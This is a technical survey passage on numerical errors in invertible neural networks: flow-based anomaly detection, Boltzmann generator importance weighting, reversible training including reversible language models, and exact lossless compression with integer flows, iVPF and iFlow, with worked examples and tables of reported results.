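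Flows can separate datasets when trained to do so. Kirichenko and colleagues trained Real NVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, and the model separated the two clearly. However, it still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so training against one kind of anomaly did not enable it to detect another.

### Detection errors that are numerical

Rounding can still cause detection errors in two situations. One is when an input's log-likelihood is so close to the threshold that a small error can change the decision. This affects few inputs if the program sums the log-determinant in float32, but more if it uses bfloat16.

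A forward pass can also return NaN, as the checkerboard model of Behrmann and colleagues did outside its training region. Comparing NaN with a threshold always returns false. A program that flags inputs when log p is below the threshold will therefore accept NaN as normal, while one that accepts inputs only when log p is above the threshold will reject it. The two rules are equivalent for ordinary numbers but treat the most extreme anomalies in opposite ways. An explicit check for NaN removes the problem.

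Checking for failed reconstructions is a poor substitute for a likelihood threshold. In those tests, it would have caught all the noise images, but no images of house numbers and fewer than half of the images in the other photographic collections.

The house-number failure would remain in exact arithmetic because it comes from what the layers have learned about neighbouring pixels. More precision or a more stable layer would not correct it. Behrmann and colleagues warn that non-invertibility threatens likelihood-based OOD detection, but their warning applies to cases where the forward pass fails numerically.

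### Small changes that alter the likelihood

A change too small to see can lower the likelihood substantially. In a flat patch of an image, uniform dequantization noise one brightness step wide has a standard deviation of 1/√12 of a step, so an affine layer that predicts the patch perfectly has an optimal scale factor of √12 per step. If one of the values the layer transforms rises by one step, its latent coordinate moves by √12, or about 3.5, and the log density falls by an average of ½ · 12 = 6 nats. Raising 100 such values by one step each, without changing the half that the layer passes through, lowers the log density by about 600 nats. This estimate covers only one layer, but it shows how easily someone could trigger a false alarm on a smooth image.

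An attacker must raise an anomalous image's likelihood to get it past a detector. Moving all the image's pixels towards grey does this without access to the model, although strong greying is visible. Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish their findings from earlier attacks on generative models, which require such access.

Neither kind of change depends on rounding. Behrmann and colleagues did exploit numerical weakness when they searched within the dequantization noise, but they were looking for large round-trip errors, not a different likelihood. The failed reconstructions they found do not show that the densities were wrong.

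In *InFlow*, Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021) added an attention mechanism to a flow and reported that it reliably detects outliers, including adversarial attacks. Recognizing an altered image is easier than withstanding changes chosen to raise the detector's own score.

### Boltzmann generators

Small errors matter much more in molecular sampling. A molecule at a fixed temperature T takes on a shape x with probability proportional to exp(−βE(x)), where E is its potential energy, β = 1/(k_B T), and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Chemists need averages over this Boltzmann distribution to calculate quantities such as free energies. The usual method, molecular dynamics, simulates the motion of the atoms in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). The molecule can stay near one stable shape for a very long time before moving to another, so a simulation may miss important shapes or visit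 them too rarely.

A Boltzmann generator, which Noé and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a flow on such incomplete data and then corrects its samples. The flow draws K independent shapes, and each gets an importance weight

w(x) = exp(−βE(x)) / p(x)

where p is the flow's density. The average of any quantity φ is then approximately

Σ w(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ)

A shape that the flow produces too often has a large p and therefore a small weight. The unknown constant that normalizes the Boltzmann distribution appears in both sums and cancels.

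Computing importance weights requires the energy and density of the same sample. *Normalizing Flow Maps* points out that if a flow denoises its samples after drawing them, it does not provide this density.

The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread:

(Σ wᵢ)² / (K · Σ wᵢ²)

The effective sample size, as a fraction of the K samples drawn, is 100 percent if all weights are equal and approaches 1/K if a single weight dominates. With 10,000 samples and an effective sample size of 3 percent, the weighted averages are about as accurate as with 300 samples drawn directly from the target distribution.

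*Scalable Boltzmann Generators for equilibrium sampling of large-scale materials* (2025) explains that coupling flows can also be trained on the energy function alone. Training draws samples from the flow and minimizes the average of log p(x) + βE(x) over them. Every step runs the flow from noise to data, so an overflow in the inverse shows up in the loss, which it would not in maximum-likelihood training.

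### How a density error changes the weights

If the computed log p(x) is too low by 0.5, the weight is too large by a factor of e^0.5, about 1.65. An error that is the same for every sample cancels in the ratio, so only differences in the error between samples matter.

Suppose a molecule has two equally likely shapes, and the flow's computed log density is too low by 0.5 throughout one of them. The importance weights for that shape are then too large by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, so its estimated probability is 1.65 / 2.65, or 62 percent, instead of 50. More samples do not help, because the estimate converges to the wrong value.

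Random errors do a different kind of damage. Tan, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Equilibrium Sampling with Sequential Boltzmann Generators*, prove that multiplying the weights by an independent random factor Y changes the effective sample size, for a large number of samples, by a factor of

(average of Y)² / (average of Y²)

If the errors in log p follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, this ratio is exp(−σ²):

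| Standard deviation of the error in log p | Remaining effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 1.8% |

Between 128 and 256, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1 apart, so rounding a log density of that size can shift it by up to 0.5 and change the importance weight by a factor of up to 1.65. In float32 the gap is only 0.000015. Running a sampler's network in low precision is therefore safer than adding up the log scale factors in low precision.

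One very wrong density can also spoil a whole batch. If log p is too low by 10 for a single sample, its weight grows 22,000-fold. Among 10,000 otherwise equally weighted samples, this one would hold 69 percent of the total weight. Tan and colleagues remove the largest 0.2 percent of weights, which would discard this sample along with 19 others, and they analyse the bias this introduces. Removing samples also hides the numerical fault, so the discarded ones are worth inspecting.

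### Comparing two densities for one sample

A program can compute the density of a sample in two ways. It can add up the log scale factors of the layers as it inverts them to generate x from the noise z, then combine the sum with log p_Z(z). Or it can later run the stored x forward through the flow to get a new latent point z′ and compute the density from that. In exact arithmetic the two results are identical.

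In the flow with eight layers that multiply by 10 and subtract 9, the log density computed from the original z can differ from the one computed by re-encoding the sample. The exact inverse maps z = 3 to 1.00000002, which float32 rounds to 1. Encoding 1 gives z′ = 1. The log-determinant is the same both times, but the Gaussian term is −4.5 for z = 3 and −0.5 for z′ = 1. The two log densities therefore differ by 4, and the importance weights differ by a factor of about 55.

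Sampling gives the density at the unrounded x, and encoding gives the density at the stored x. Comparing them does not show which gives better averages, but a difference of more than a few hundredths is a reason to repeat the calculation in float64.

Agreement between the two passes is weaker evidence, because both may round the sum of the log scale factors in the same way and share the error. The comparison also covers only shapes that the flow generates, so it cannot reveal a stable shape that the flow has missed.

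### Invertibility and precision in recent samplers

Tan and colleagues built their sampler on TarFlow, partly because its likelihoods are exact and quick to compute. They compared it with ECNF++, a continuous flow that moves atoms along a path defined by a differential equation. A solver has to integrate this equation in steps, so both the samples and the densities contain discretization errors.

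On alanine tetrapeptide and hexa-alanine, the unweighted samples of ECNF++ overlapped well with the reference simulation, but the reweighted samples did not. Tan and colleagues conclude that the likelihood calculation introduced the error. They saw a similar pattern on the smaller alanine dipeptide with a coupling flow that adds extra coordinates to the molecule. That flow is exactly invertible, but computing the density of the molecule alone requires an average over the extra coordinates, which the program estimates from 20 draws. The flow's effective sample size was below 0.1 percent.

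*FALCON*, whose network has no built-in inverse, generates a molecule in 4 to 16 steps and computes the full Jacobian of each step. Alanine dipeptide has 66 coordinates, so computing a density over four steps takes about 264 network evaluations.

The change-of-variables formula gives the correct density for a normalizing flow only if no two noise points map to the same molecule. If two did, the true density would be the sum of their contributions, but the computed density would include only one. If the contributions were equal, the computed log p would be too low by 0.69 and the importance weight would be twice its correct value.

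Running FALCON backwards with its own network left round-trip errors of about 10⁻². These errors alone do not make the density wrong, because the density formula uses the Jacobian of the generating direction and requires only that an inverse exist. A separately trained network reduced the error to 10⁻⁴, which is better evidence that an inverse exists. If this network recovers two noise points to within 10⁻⁴, they can share an output only if they lie within 2 × 10⁻⁴ of each other. The test covers only the sampled points, and the FALCON paper acknowledges that the method cannot efficiently guarantee correct likelihoods.

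RegFlow keeps an invertible architecture but trains it by regression instead of maximum likelihood, to match an existing invertible map such as a trained continuous flow. The table gives effective sample sizes in percent, as reported in *FALCON*. FALCON-A is a version of FALCON with a different training loss. The best RegFlow model uses spline layers.

| Sampler | Alanine dipeptide | Tri-alanine | Alanine tetrapeptide | Hexa-alanine |
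|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECNF++ | 27.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| RegFlow | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | not reported |
| TarFlow sampler of Tan and colleagues | 3.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| FALCON | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| FALCON-A | 9.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
| FALCON's network as a continuous flow | 26.4 | 12.5 | 12.9 | 12.8 |

The exactly invertible flows do not perform best on any molecule. For Gaussian log weights, an effective sample size of 3 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.9. Float32 rounding errors of 0.01 would be negligible by comparison, so the main limit on these flows is probably how well they fit the molecule's distribution.

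The last row also supports the diagnosis of ECNF++, since it shows that a continuous flow can do well on larger molecules. That flow used a solver tolerance of 10⁻⁵, tighter than the 10⁻⁴ used by Tan and colleagues. But it also used a different network, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from precision.

*Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (2026) avoids the Jacobian. Its sampler, SCALLOP, gets the density from a single forward pass of a network. It reaches 8.8 percent on both alanine dipeptide and tri-alanine, between the results for FALCON and FALCON-A.

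A high effective sample size does not prove that the densities are right, because it is calculated from weights that depend on those same densities. FALCON-A has a higher effective sample size than FALCON for all four molecules. Yet on alanine tetrapeptide, the Wasserstein distance between its reweighted energies and those of the reference simulation is 2.93, compared with 0.69 for FALCON and 1.07 for the TarFlow sampler.

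## Memory-saving training and lossless compression

Memory-saving training and lossless compression both require recovering a particular input. Training can tolerate a small error in that input, but lossless compression requires an exact match. In sampling, a rounding error that amounts to a slightly different noise draw is acceptable because any plausible image will do.

### Recomputing activations

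Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, works from a network's last layer to its first. At each layer, it needs the activations, the intermediate values from the forward pass, to compute how the loss depends on that layer's weights. An ordinary implementation stores the activations for every layer, so memory use grows with depth.

Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, removed most of this storage. They built image classifiers from blocks of two additive coupling layers:

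y₁ = x₁ + t₁(x₂)
y₂ = x₂ + t₂(y₁)

After the forward pass, the program keeps only the output of the last block. The backward pass then repeats three steps for each block:

1. Recover the block's input by subtraction: x₂ = y₂ − t₂(y₁), then x₁ = y₁ − t₁(x₂).
2. Backpropagate through t₁ and t₂ at the recovered values, which gives the gradients for their weights and the derivatives of the loss with respect to x₁ and x₂.
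3. Discard y₁ and y₂ and move to the preceding block.

Activation memory no longer depends on the number of blocks, but the program has to evaluate every network once more. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, this adds a third to the total. Gomez and colleagues found the two passes about equally expensive on graphics processors, so the overhead is closer to 50 percent. Layers that lower the image resolution by discarding values have no inverse, so the program still stores activations for those layers.

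The restriction hardly affected accuracy. On ImageNet, a reversible network misclassified 23.10 percent of images, compared with 23.01 percent for a conventional network of similar size. Gomez and colleagues also trained a 600-layer network on a single graphics processor, though very slowly.

Checkpointing avoids inversion by storing the activations of a few layers and recomputing the rest forward from the nearest stored layer. For L equal layers, the simple version needs memory for about 2√L of them (20 when L = 100) and about as much computation as a reversible network. It therefore saves less memory than a reversible network, but an exploding inverse cannot affect it.

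### From a wrong reconstruction to a wrong gradient

If a layer multiplies an activation x by a weight w, the gradient for w is x times the derivative from the layer above. If x should be 1 but is reconstructed as 1.1, this gradient is 10 percent too large. The backward pass also uses the wrong value to compute the derivatives for all earlier layers. Since reconstruction starts at the output, the earliest layers usually receive the least accurate gradients.

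Averaging over a batch of images can cancel small random errors, but it can't remove an Inf or a NaN. One failed image can therefore invalidate the whole batch's gradient, and a single update with that gradient can corrupt the weights.

Gomez and colleagues compared gradients computed from stored and reconstructed activations in their additive networks, using float32. The angle between the two gradients grew during training on CIFAR-10 but stayed small, and both methods reached almost the same loss and accuracy.

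Behrmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with additive and affine classifiers. They trained both with stored activations, saved checkpoints during training, and measured the angle on 40 batches at each checkpoint. The angle stayed small for the additive model, but for the affine model it rose quickly and then became NaN, so the affine model could not have trained on reconstructed activations.

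Memory-saving training requires an accurate inverse only near the training images, a weaker requirement than for a flow that must handle unfamiliar inputs. But a classification loss has no likelihood term to stabilize the inverse. It also rewards the network for ignoring differences between images of the same class, which are needed to reconstruct the inputs.

### Accurate classifiers with broken inverses

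Behrmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers resemble Glow. Each has three levels of 16 coupling blocks, followed by a small layer that turns the 3,072 outputs into scores for ten classes. The table shows the models that use 1×1 convolutions, trained with and without the two penalties that Behrmann and colleagues tested as remedies.

| Layers | Penalty | Test accuracy | Round-trip error | Smallest singular value | Largest singular value | Condition number |
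|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | none | 89.73% | 0.043 | 0.061 | 4,400 | 72,000 |
| Additive | finite differences | 89.71% | 0.0011 | 0.087 | 26 | 300 |
| Additive | likelihood | 89.52% | 0.00099 | 0.039 | 66 | 1,700 |
| Affine | none | 89.07% | Inf | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² | 1,700 | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Affine | finite differences | 89.47% | 0.00096 | 0.096 | 15 | 160 |
| Affine | likelihood | 89.71% | 0.0013 | 0.035 | 77 | 2,200 |

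The affine model without a penalty classified images almost as well as the others, because classification uses only the forward pass. A user could not have detected the problem with its inverse from its accuracy or training loss. Replacing the 1×1 convolutions with fixed channel shuffles did not help. The resulting affine model had a smallest singular value of 1.7 × 10⁻¹² and returned NaN, so learned mixing matrices did not cause the failure.

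The value 1.9 × 10⁻¹² means little more than "close to zero", because rounding in the decomposition can shift it by about 2 × 10⁻¹³ or more even in float64. The condition number of 8.6 × 10¹⁴ is equally uncertain.

The additive model remained invertible without either penalty, though its forward direction stretched some displacements 4,400-fold. Both penalties reduced this stretching and cut the round-trip error about 40-fold, so forward errors probably contributed to the original round-trip error of 0.043, which is tiny when spread over 3,072 values.

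### Two penalties that repair the inverse

The finite-difference penalty measures how far the network and its inverse move a slightly displaced point:

(1/ε) · ‖F(x + εv) − F(x)‖ + (1/ε) · ‖F⁻¹(z + εv′) − F⁻¹(z)‖

Here z is F(x), v and v′ are random directions of length 1, and ε is 0.1. With a much smaller ε, computing the penalty would mean subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which loses precision. Training adds this penalty to the classification loss with a small weight, 10⁻⁴ for the affine model in the table. Penalizing the Jacobian itself would be more direct, but it requires backpropagating through derivatives, which is hard to combine with recomputed activations.

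A random direction may seem unlikely to reveal one bad direction among 3,072. For small displacements, however, the squared stretching averages

(r₁² + … + r_d²) / d

where r₁ to r_d are the singular values of the map in question. A single singular value of 5 × 10¹¹ in the inverse gives a typical stretching of about 10¹⁰, even if all the others are 1. The penalty therefore reacts strongly to an exploding inverse. It hardly notices a single singular value of 26, which raises the average by only about 0.2.

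The other penalty is the usual likelihood loss of a normalizing flow, multiplied by a small weight λ (10⁻⁵ in the table). It adds almost no computation, because the forward pass already computes the log-determinant.

Both penalties made the affine model invertible without lowering its accuracy. The differences of a few tenths of a percentage point in the table are too small to rank the models. Raising the penalty weight to λ = 10⁻³, however, lowered the affine model's accuracy to 83.28 percent.

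Behrmann and colleagues write that stronger penalties give smaller condition numbers. Their results support this for the finite-difference penalty but not for the likelihood penalty. Raising the likelihood penalty's weight λ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ increased the affine model's condition number from 2,200 to 10,000, while the round-trip error fell from 0.0013 to 0.0007. The condition number also depends on how much the forward map stretches its inputs, so it is an imperfect guide to the quality of the inverse.

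When training already recomputed its activations, applying the finite-difference penalty at every step made an epoch take 3.04 times as long, 854 seconds instead of 281. Applying it at every tenth step stabilized the models about as well and made an epoch take 1.26 times as long as it did without the penalty.

With either penalty, the angle between true and recomputed gradients stayed small in the affine model throughout training. The penalties apply only near the training images, so they do not make the network invertible everywhere.

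### Reversible language models

Recent work applies the same idea to language models, whose activations take up a large share of memory when texts are long. Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*, describe three reversible designs. One alternates two additive updates, as in the blocks of Gomez and colleagues, with an attention layer and an ordinary feed-forward network as the shifts. Another, the midpoint design, computes each layer's state h from the two before it:

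hₗ₊₁ = hₗ₋₁ + c · f(hₗ)

Here f is a transformer block and c is a fixed number. Given two neighbouring states, a program can recover the one before them as hₗ₋₁ = hₗ₊₁ − c · f(hₗ). Gal and colleagues put the overhead of recomputation at 30 to 50 percent. The memory saved allows larger batches, which can make training faster overall. The group's models performed at least as well as conventional ones.

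Their stability analysis shows why additive updates alone do not guarantee an accurate inverse. Replace f(h) by λh, where λ stands for an eigenvalue of the block's Jacobian. Errors then grow or shrink by a factor r per layer, where

r² − cλ · r − 1 = 0

The two solutions multiply to −1, so if one is larger than 1 in magnitude, the other is smaller than 1, and the component that shrinks in the forward direction grows in the inverse. For cλ = 0.1, the solutions are 1.051 and −0.951, so errors can grow about 150-fold over 100 layers in either direction. A relative error of one rounding unit would become about 10⁻⁵ in float32, but more than 0.5 in bfloat16.

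Errors stay bounded in both directions only if λ is purely imaginary and |cλ| < 2. The third design, leapfrog, computes hₗ₊₁ = 2hₗ − hₗ₋₁ + c · f(hₗ) and instead requires λ to be real and negative. A trained transformer is unlikely to satisfy either condition exactly, and Gal and colleagues call reversible networks only marginally stable.

They also propose a way to convert existing models:

hₗ₊₁ = a · hₗ₋₁ + (1 − a) · hₗ + c · f(hₗ)

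The numbers a are random and average zero, so on average the update matches that of an ordinary transformer. But recovering hₗ₋₁ requires dividing by a, whose magnitude can be as small as 0.5, so the inverse again has a scale factor, although a bounded one.

In *Reversible Foundations*, Shravan (2026) used a reversible design based on the work of Gal and colleagues to train a 120-billion-parameter language model on one machine with eight GPUs. Only part of the model handles each token, and at this size training updated 2.26 billion parameters added on top of compressed expert weights. The model reached a training loss of 1.78.

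This result shows that the recomputed gradients were good enough to learn from, but not how accurate they were. Shravan presented it as evidence of feasibility and speed, and did not compare the model with a non-reversible one of the same size, which would not have fitted in memory. Gomez and Behrmann each measured angles in small image classifiers, so their measurements are weak evidence about models of this size, especially at lower precision.

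### Fixed-point arithmetic

Additive layers can avoid reconstruction errors entirely. Gomez and colleagues suggest storing the values passed between layers as fixed-point numbers (whole multiples of a fixed step), while still using floating-point arithmetic inside the shift networks.

Suppose the step is 0.001, x₂ is 0.123 and the network computes a shift of 4.56789. The program rounds the shift to 4.568 and adds it to x₂, which gives 4.691. The inverse has an exact copy of x₁, so it computes the same rounded shift, and 4.691 − 4.568 is exactly 0.123. Rounding changed the shift slightly but lost no digits of x₂. A steep shift network also does no harm, because there is no initial error to amplify.

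Scaling is generally not a bijection on values rounded to three decimal places. With a scale factor of 0.1, 0.123 becomes 0.0123, which rounds to 0.012, and dividing by 0.1 returns 0.120. About ten inputs share each output. With a scale factor of 10, each input has its own output, but nine out of ten possible outputs correspond to no input.

A program can still invert the layer if it saves the bits that rounding discards. Behrmann and colleagues point out that Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams did this when they ran training backwards. With a scale factor of 0.1, each value loses 3.3 bits per layer, and saving those bits takes about a tenth of the memory of a float32 activation.

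Fixed-point inversion also requires the shift network to give the same result in both passes. If a different order of addition turns a shift of 4.5674999 into 4.5675001, the rounded shift changes by a full step. The reconstruction is then wrong, and later steps of the inverse can amplify the error.

### Why compression needs every bit

A flow-based lossless compressor maps an image x to a latent point z and passes z to an entropy coder, a program that assigns short codes to probable values. To decompress, it recovers z from the bits and applies the flow's inverse.

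In lossless compression, the decoded data must match the original exactly, as users of medical and astronomical images require. A small error usually grows, because later steps of the inverse depend on the wrong value. In flows that set some latent values aside early, the decoder computes the probabilities for those values from the remaining ones. If an error in the remaining values makes these probabilities wrong, the decoder misreads the rest of the file.

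Rounding the latent point and storing a correction for each pixel would be lossless, but Hoogeboom, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) found in *Integer Discrete Flows and Lossless Compression* that it compresses poorly. With a coarse grid, the latent points took few bits to store but the corrections took many. A fine grid had the opposite effect, and the total was large in every case.

### Integer flows

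Hoogeboom and colleagues avoid the problem by using only whole numbers. An integer discrete flow keeps three quarters of the values, x₁, and changes the rest by a rounded shift:

y₂ = x₂ + round(t(x₁))

Hoogeboom and colleagues use the fixed-point additive layer with a step of 1. It maps the integers one-to-one onto the integers, so the probability of an image equals the probability of its latent point, with no Jacobian determinant. They leave out multiplication because its outputs would not cover all the integers.

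The rounded value of t usually stays the same when t changes slightly, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore computes gradients as if t were not rounded. These gradients are biased, and Hoogeboom and colleagues found that adding layers eventually worsened the results.

On CIFAR-10, the flow compressed images to 3.34 bits per dimension, compared with 5.89 for PNG. Rounding worsened the score only slightly, from 3.31 for a continuous version of the same model to a theoretical 3.32 for the integer version.

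van den Berg, Gritsenko and colleagues (2020), in *IDF++*, defended integer flows against the claim that discrete flows are inherently less flexible than continuous ones. They proved that the claim does not hold here, because a finite set of pixel values sits inside an infinite grid of integers, where the map has room to rearrange it. They also found that the biased gradients matter less than Hoogeboom and colleagues had thought and depend strongly on the network design. Their improved model needed only half as many layers to match or beat the original.

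### Local bits-back coding

Ho, Lohn and Abbeel (2019), in *Compression with Flows via Local Bits-Back Coding*, keep an ordinary trained flow, including its affine layers. They use the inverse only to predict the input, and they store the difference between the prediction and the input. They avoid most of the extra storage with bits-back coding, in which the encoder uses bits already in the file to make random choices and the decoder later recovers those bits.

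For one coordinate x of an affine layer with scale factor g and shift t, the encoder takes three steps:

1. Read some bits from the file and use them to choose a value z from a narrow Gaussian with mean g · x + t and standard deviation σ · g.
2. Encode x with a Gaussian of mean (z − t)/g and standard deviation σ.
3. Pass z to the next layer, which encodes it in the same way.

The decoder first recovers z from the later layers, then decodes x using the same Gaussian as the encoder. It can then use both values to work out which bits the encoder used to choose z and return them to the bitstream.

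The method is lossless for any σ, because the file contains x itself and the inverse supplies only the mean of a distribution. An inaccurate inverse makes the file longer but does not change the image. If the mean is off by Δ in one coordinate, the file grows by about 0.72 · (Δ/σ)² bits. Ho and colleagues used σ = 2⁻¹⁴, so an error of 10⁻⁴ would add about 1.9 bits. Errors do not build up across layers, because the decoder restores the exact value at each layer.

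The first two steps together require about −log₂ g bits. For a scale factor of g = 0.1, this is 3.3 bits, the same amount of information that the layer loses through rounding. The negative base-2 log-determinant is therefore the number of bits that a compressor has to store to undo the layers.

Ho and colleagues used a Flow++ model to compress CIFAR-10 to 3.118 bits per dimension, very close to the theoretical limit of 3.116 given by the model's own score. But the encoder needs about 40 existing bits per dimension to start, which for one CIFAR-10 image is about 15 kilobytes, five times the image's uncompressed size. This overhead is negligible for a long series of images, because bits from earlier images can be used to encode later ones, but it makes the method impractical for a single small image.

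The method also encodes and decodes values at every layer. In Zhang and colleagues' test for *iVPF*, this took 97 milliseconds, while the neural networks took 14.

### Carrying the remainder

*iVPF* makes the scaling exactly reversible if the scale factors in each layer multiply to 1. It writes every scale factor as a fraction and carries the remainder from each integer division to the next coordinate.

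Take the values 40, 50 and 60 with the scale factors 8/6, 6/11 and 11/8, and start with a remainder of 3:

| Value | Multiply and add the remainder | Divide | Output | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 × 40 + 3 = 323 | by 6 | 53 | 5 |
| 50 | 6 × 50 + 5 = 305 | by 11 | 27 | 8 |
| 60 | 11 × 60 + 8 = 668 | by 8 | 83 | 4 |

The outputs are close to the exact products, 53.3, 27.3 and 82.5. The inverse starts from the last row, where 8 × 83 + 4 = 668, divided by 11, gives 60 with remainder 8. Then 11 × 27 + 8 = 305, divided by 6, gives 50 with remainder 5. Finally, 6 × 53 + 5 = 323, divided by 8, gives 40 and the original remainder of 3.

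The remainder also separates 49 from 50, which ordinary rounding would merge. Both become 27, but 49 leaves a remainder of 2, while 50 leaves 8.

Each fraction's denominator must equal the next fraction's numerator. Dividing by 6, for example, leaves a remainder from 0 to 5, and the next step multiplies by 6, so two different values cannot give the same result when the remainder is added. The last denominator must equal the first numerator, here 8, so that the final remainder can enter the next layer. This is possible because the scale factors multiply to 1.

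The program then adds a rounded shift, as in an integer flow. It treats a 1×1 convolution similarly, splitting the matrix into triangular parts and adding rounded sums of other channels. A single remainder passes through the entire model, and storing it at the end takes 16 bits, or 0.005 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image.

The flow also needs a grid finer than whole pixel values, so the encoder fills in six extra binary digits per value with bits borrowed from the file, compared with 40 in local bits-back coding. The program calls the entropy coder twice per image instead of 188 times.

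### Scaling by any factor

*iFlow* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2021) removes the condition that the scale factors multiply to 1. It stores each remainder in the compressed file instead of passing it to the next coordinate.

In a simplified form, the file is one large integer c. To append a digit s between 0 and R − 1, the program replaces c by c · R + s. To remove the digit, it divides c by R, which gives s as the remainder and the previous c as the quotient. With R = 10, these steps add a decimal digit to the end of a number and then remove it.

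Suppose the scale factor is 3/10, the value is 17 and c is 20. The program scales the value as follows:

1. Take a digit out of c with R = 3. Since 20 = 3 × 6 + 2, the digit is 2 and c becomes 6.
2. Compute 3 × 17 + 2 = 53.
3. Divide by 10, which gives the output 5 and the remainder 3.
4. Append the remainder to c with R = 10, which gives 63.

The inverse takes the digit 3 out of 63, which leaves c = 6. It computes 10 × 5 + 3 = 53 and divides by 3 to get 17 with remainder 2. Appending this remainder to c gives 3 × 6 + 2 = 20, so both the value and the file match their originals.

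On average, the step lengthens the file by log₂(10/3), or about 1.7 bits, which is again −log₂ of the scale factor. A factor above 1 shortens the file, because the program removes more information than it puts back. The digit it removes fills the gaps that scaling up would otherwise leave between the outputs.

iFlow handles curved functions by replacing them with short straight segments, so it can use the Flow++ model that Ho and colleagues used. Both methods reached 3.118 bits per dimension, but the coding time fell from 116 to 21 milliseconds. Much of the gain comes from the simple way of storing digits. On a single processor thread, it encoded 380 million digits per second, compared with 5 million for the coder used in local bits-back coding.

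*iFlow* gives these scores for standard image collections, in bits per dimension:

| Method | Scale factors | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet 32 × 32 | ImageNet 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | not a flow | 5.87 | 6.39 | 5.71 |
| Integer discrete flow | none | 3.34 | 4.18 | 3.90 |
| IDF++ | none | 3.26 | 4.12 | 3.81 |
| iVPF | product of 1 | 3.20 | 4.03 | 3.75 |
| Local bits-back coding | any | 3.12 | 3.88 | 3.70 |
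| iFlow | any | 3.12 | 3.88 | 3.70 |

Scores improve as the restrictions on scaling loosen, but the models also differ in other ways. Flow++ has more elaborate coupling layers and learns its dequantization noise, so the table does not isolate the effect of the scale factors.

The integer arithmetic guarantees an exact inverse, but it does not guarantee that the latent point is close to the original flow's. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the difference grows only in proportion to the number of layers. The constant factor in that estimate depends on the layers' Lipschitz constants, so the difference could be much larger for a flow that strongly amplifies errors in the forward direction. This would make the compressed file longer but would not damage the image. In their tests the effect was small, with file sizes within about 0.002 bits per dimension of the theoretical value.

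Unlike the inverse of the public Glow model, exact recovery does not require images similar to the training data. An iFlow model trained on small ImageNet images compressed CIFAR-10 to 3.36 bits per dimension, compared with 3.12 for a model trained on CIFAR-10. When compression would make an image larger, Hoogeboom and colleagues store the original pixels and use one extra bit to mark the choice.

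## Limiting the scale or replacing the affine layer

The simplest way to stop an inverse from dividing by tiny numbers is to choose a scale function that cannot produce them. Other designs drop the multiplication, replace it with a curve that leaves large values unchanged, or change the noise distribution so that the layers can stretch it less.

### Scale factors between 0.5 and 1

Behrmann and colleagues squeeze the sigmoid into the range from 0.5 to 1. One formula with this range is

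g(s) = ½ + ½ · sigmoid(s)

Dividing by g can at most double an error in the changed coordinate, and the extra computation is negligible. But this limit is per layer, so if 32 layers all change the same coordinate, the inverse can enlarge an error by up to 2³², or about 4.3 × 10⁹. A float32 rounding error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ could then grow to 256. The limit also doesn't cover errors that enter through the kept half.

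The narrow range also makes it harder to fit clustered data. In the earlier example of two clusters at ±3 with σ = 0.5, the log-determinant is about 17.5 lower in the gap than at the centre of a cluster. A layer with this scale function can contribute at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 to that difference for each coordinate it changes, so reproducing the full difference in one coordinate takes at least 26 layers.

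On photographs, the restriction cost nothing measurable. These are the scores of the three Glow models that Behrmann and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, in bits per dimension:

| Coupling layers | Training images | Test images | Likelihoods of the model's own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3.29 | 3.55 | reliable |
| Affine, ordinary scale | 3.27 | 3.51 | unreliable |
| Affine, scale from 0.5 to 1 | 3.25 | 3.50 | reliable |

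The difference between 3.50 and 3.51 is too small to show that the restricted model is better, since a change of hardware alone shifted the scores of Ho and colleagues by as much. The comparison shows that a flow can avoid this instability without a worse likelihood, but not that the restricted model is safe everywhere. The search within the dequantization noise of CelebA images also produced NaNs in an affine model with this scale.

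### Soft clamps

Ardizzone, Lüth and colleagues (2019), in *Guided Image Generation with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks*, limit the exponent instead of the scale factor. They replace the network output s with

c(s) = (2α/π) · arctan(s/α)

and use exp(c(s)) as the scale factor. Since c(s) stays between −α and α, their usual choice of α = 1.9 keeps the scale factor between 0.15 and 6.7. Real NVP's experiments used a similar limit, but with a learned bound that training could raise. Here α is fixed.

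The paper describes c(s) as approximately equal to s for small s, but its slope at zero is 2/π, so it shrinks small outputs by about a third. This should do little harm, because the network can learn larger outputs to compensate. Ardizzone's doctoral thesis, *Conditional Invertible Generative Models for Supervised Problems*, uses α · tanh(s/α), whose slope at zero is exactly 1. However, the hyperbolic tangent flattens much faster. At s = 10α, its slope is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.006 for the arctangent, so a network whose outputs have become extreme receives almost no gradient to correct them.

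The thesis presents α as controlling the tradeoff between stability and expressiveness. The layer becomes additive as α approaches 0 and approaches an ordinary affine layer as α grows.

The evidence for the clamp concerns training stability. Ardizzone and colleagues built flows that colour greyscale photographs or draw handwritten digits, then removed their design changes one at a time. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, training was stable only with both the clamp and a new way of lowering the image resolution. Without them, training needed much lower learning rates and a more careful choice of initial weights. They did not report round-trip errors. The clamp alone was not enough for large models. According to the thesis, these also needed gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient at each update, to train at useful learning rates.

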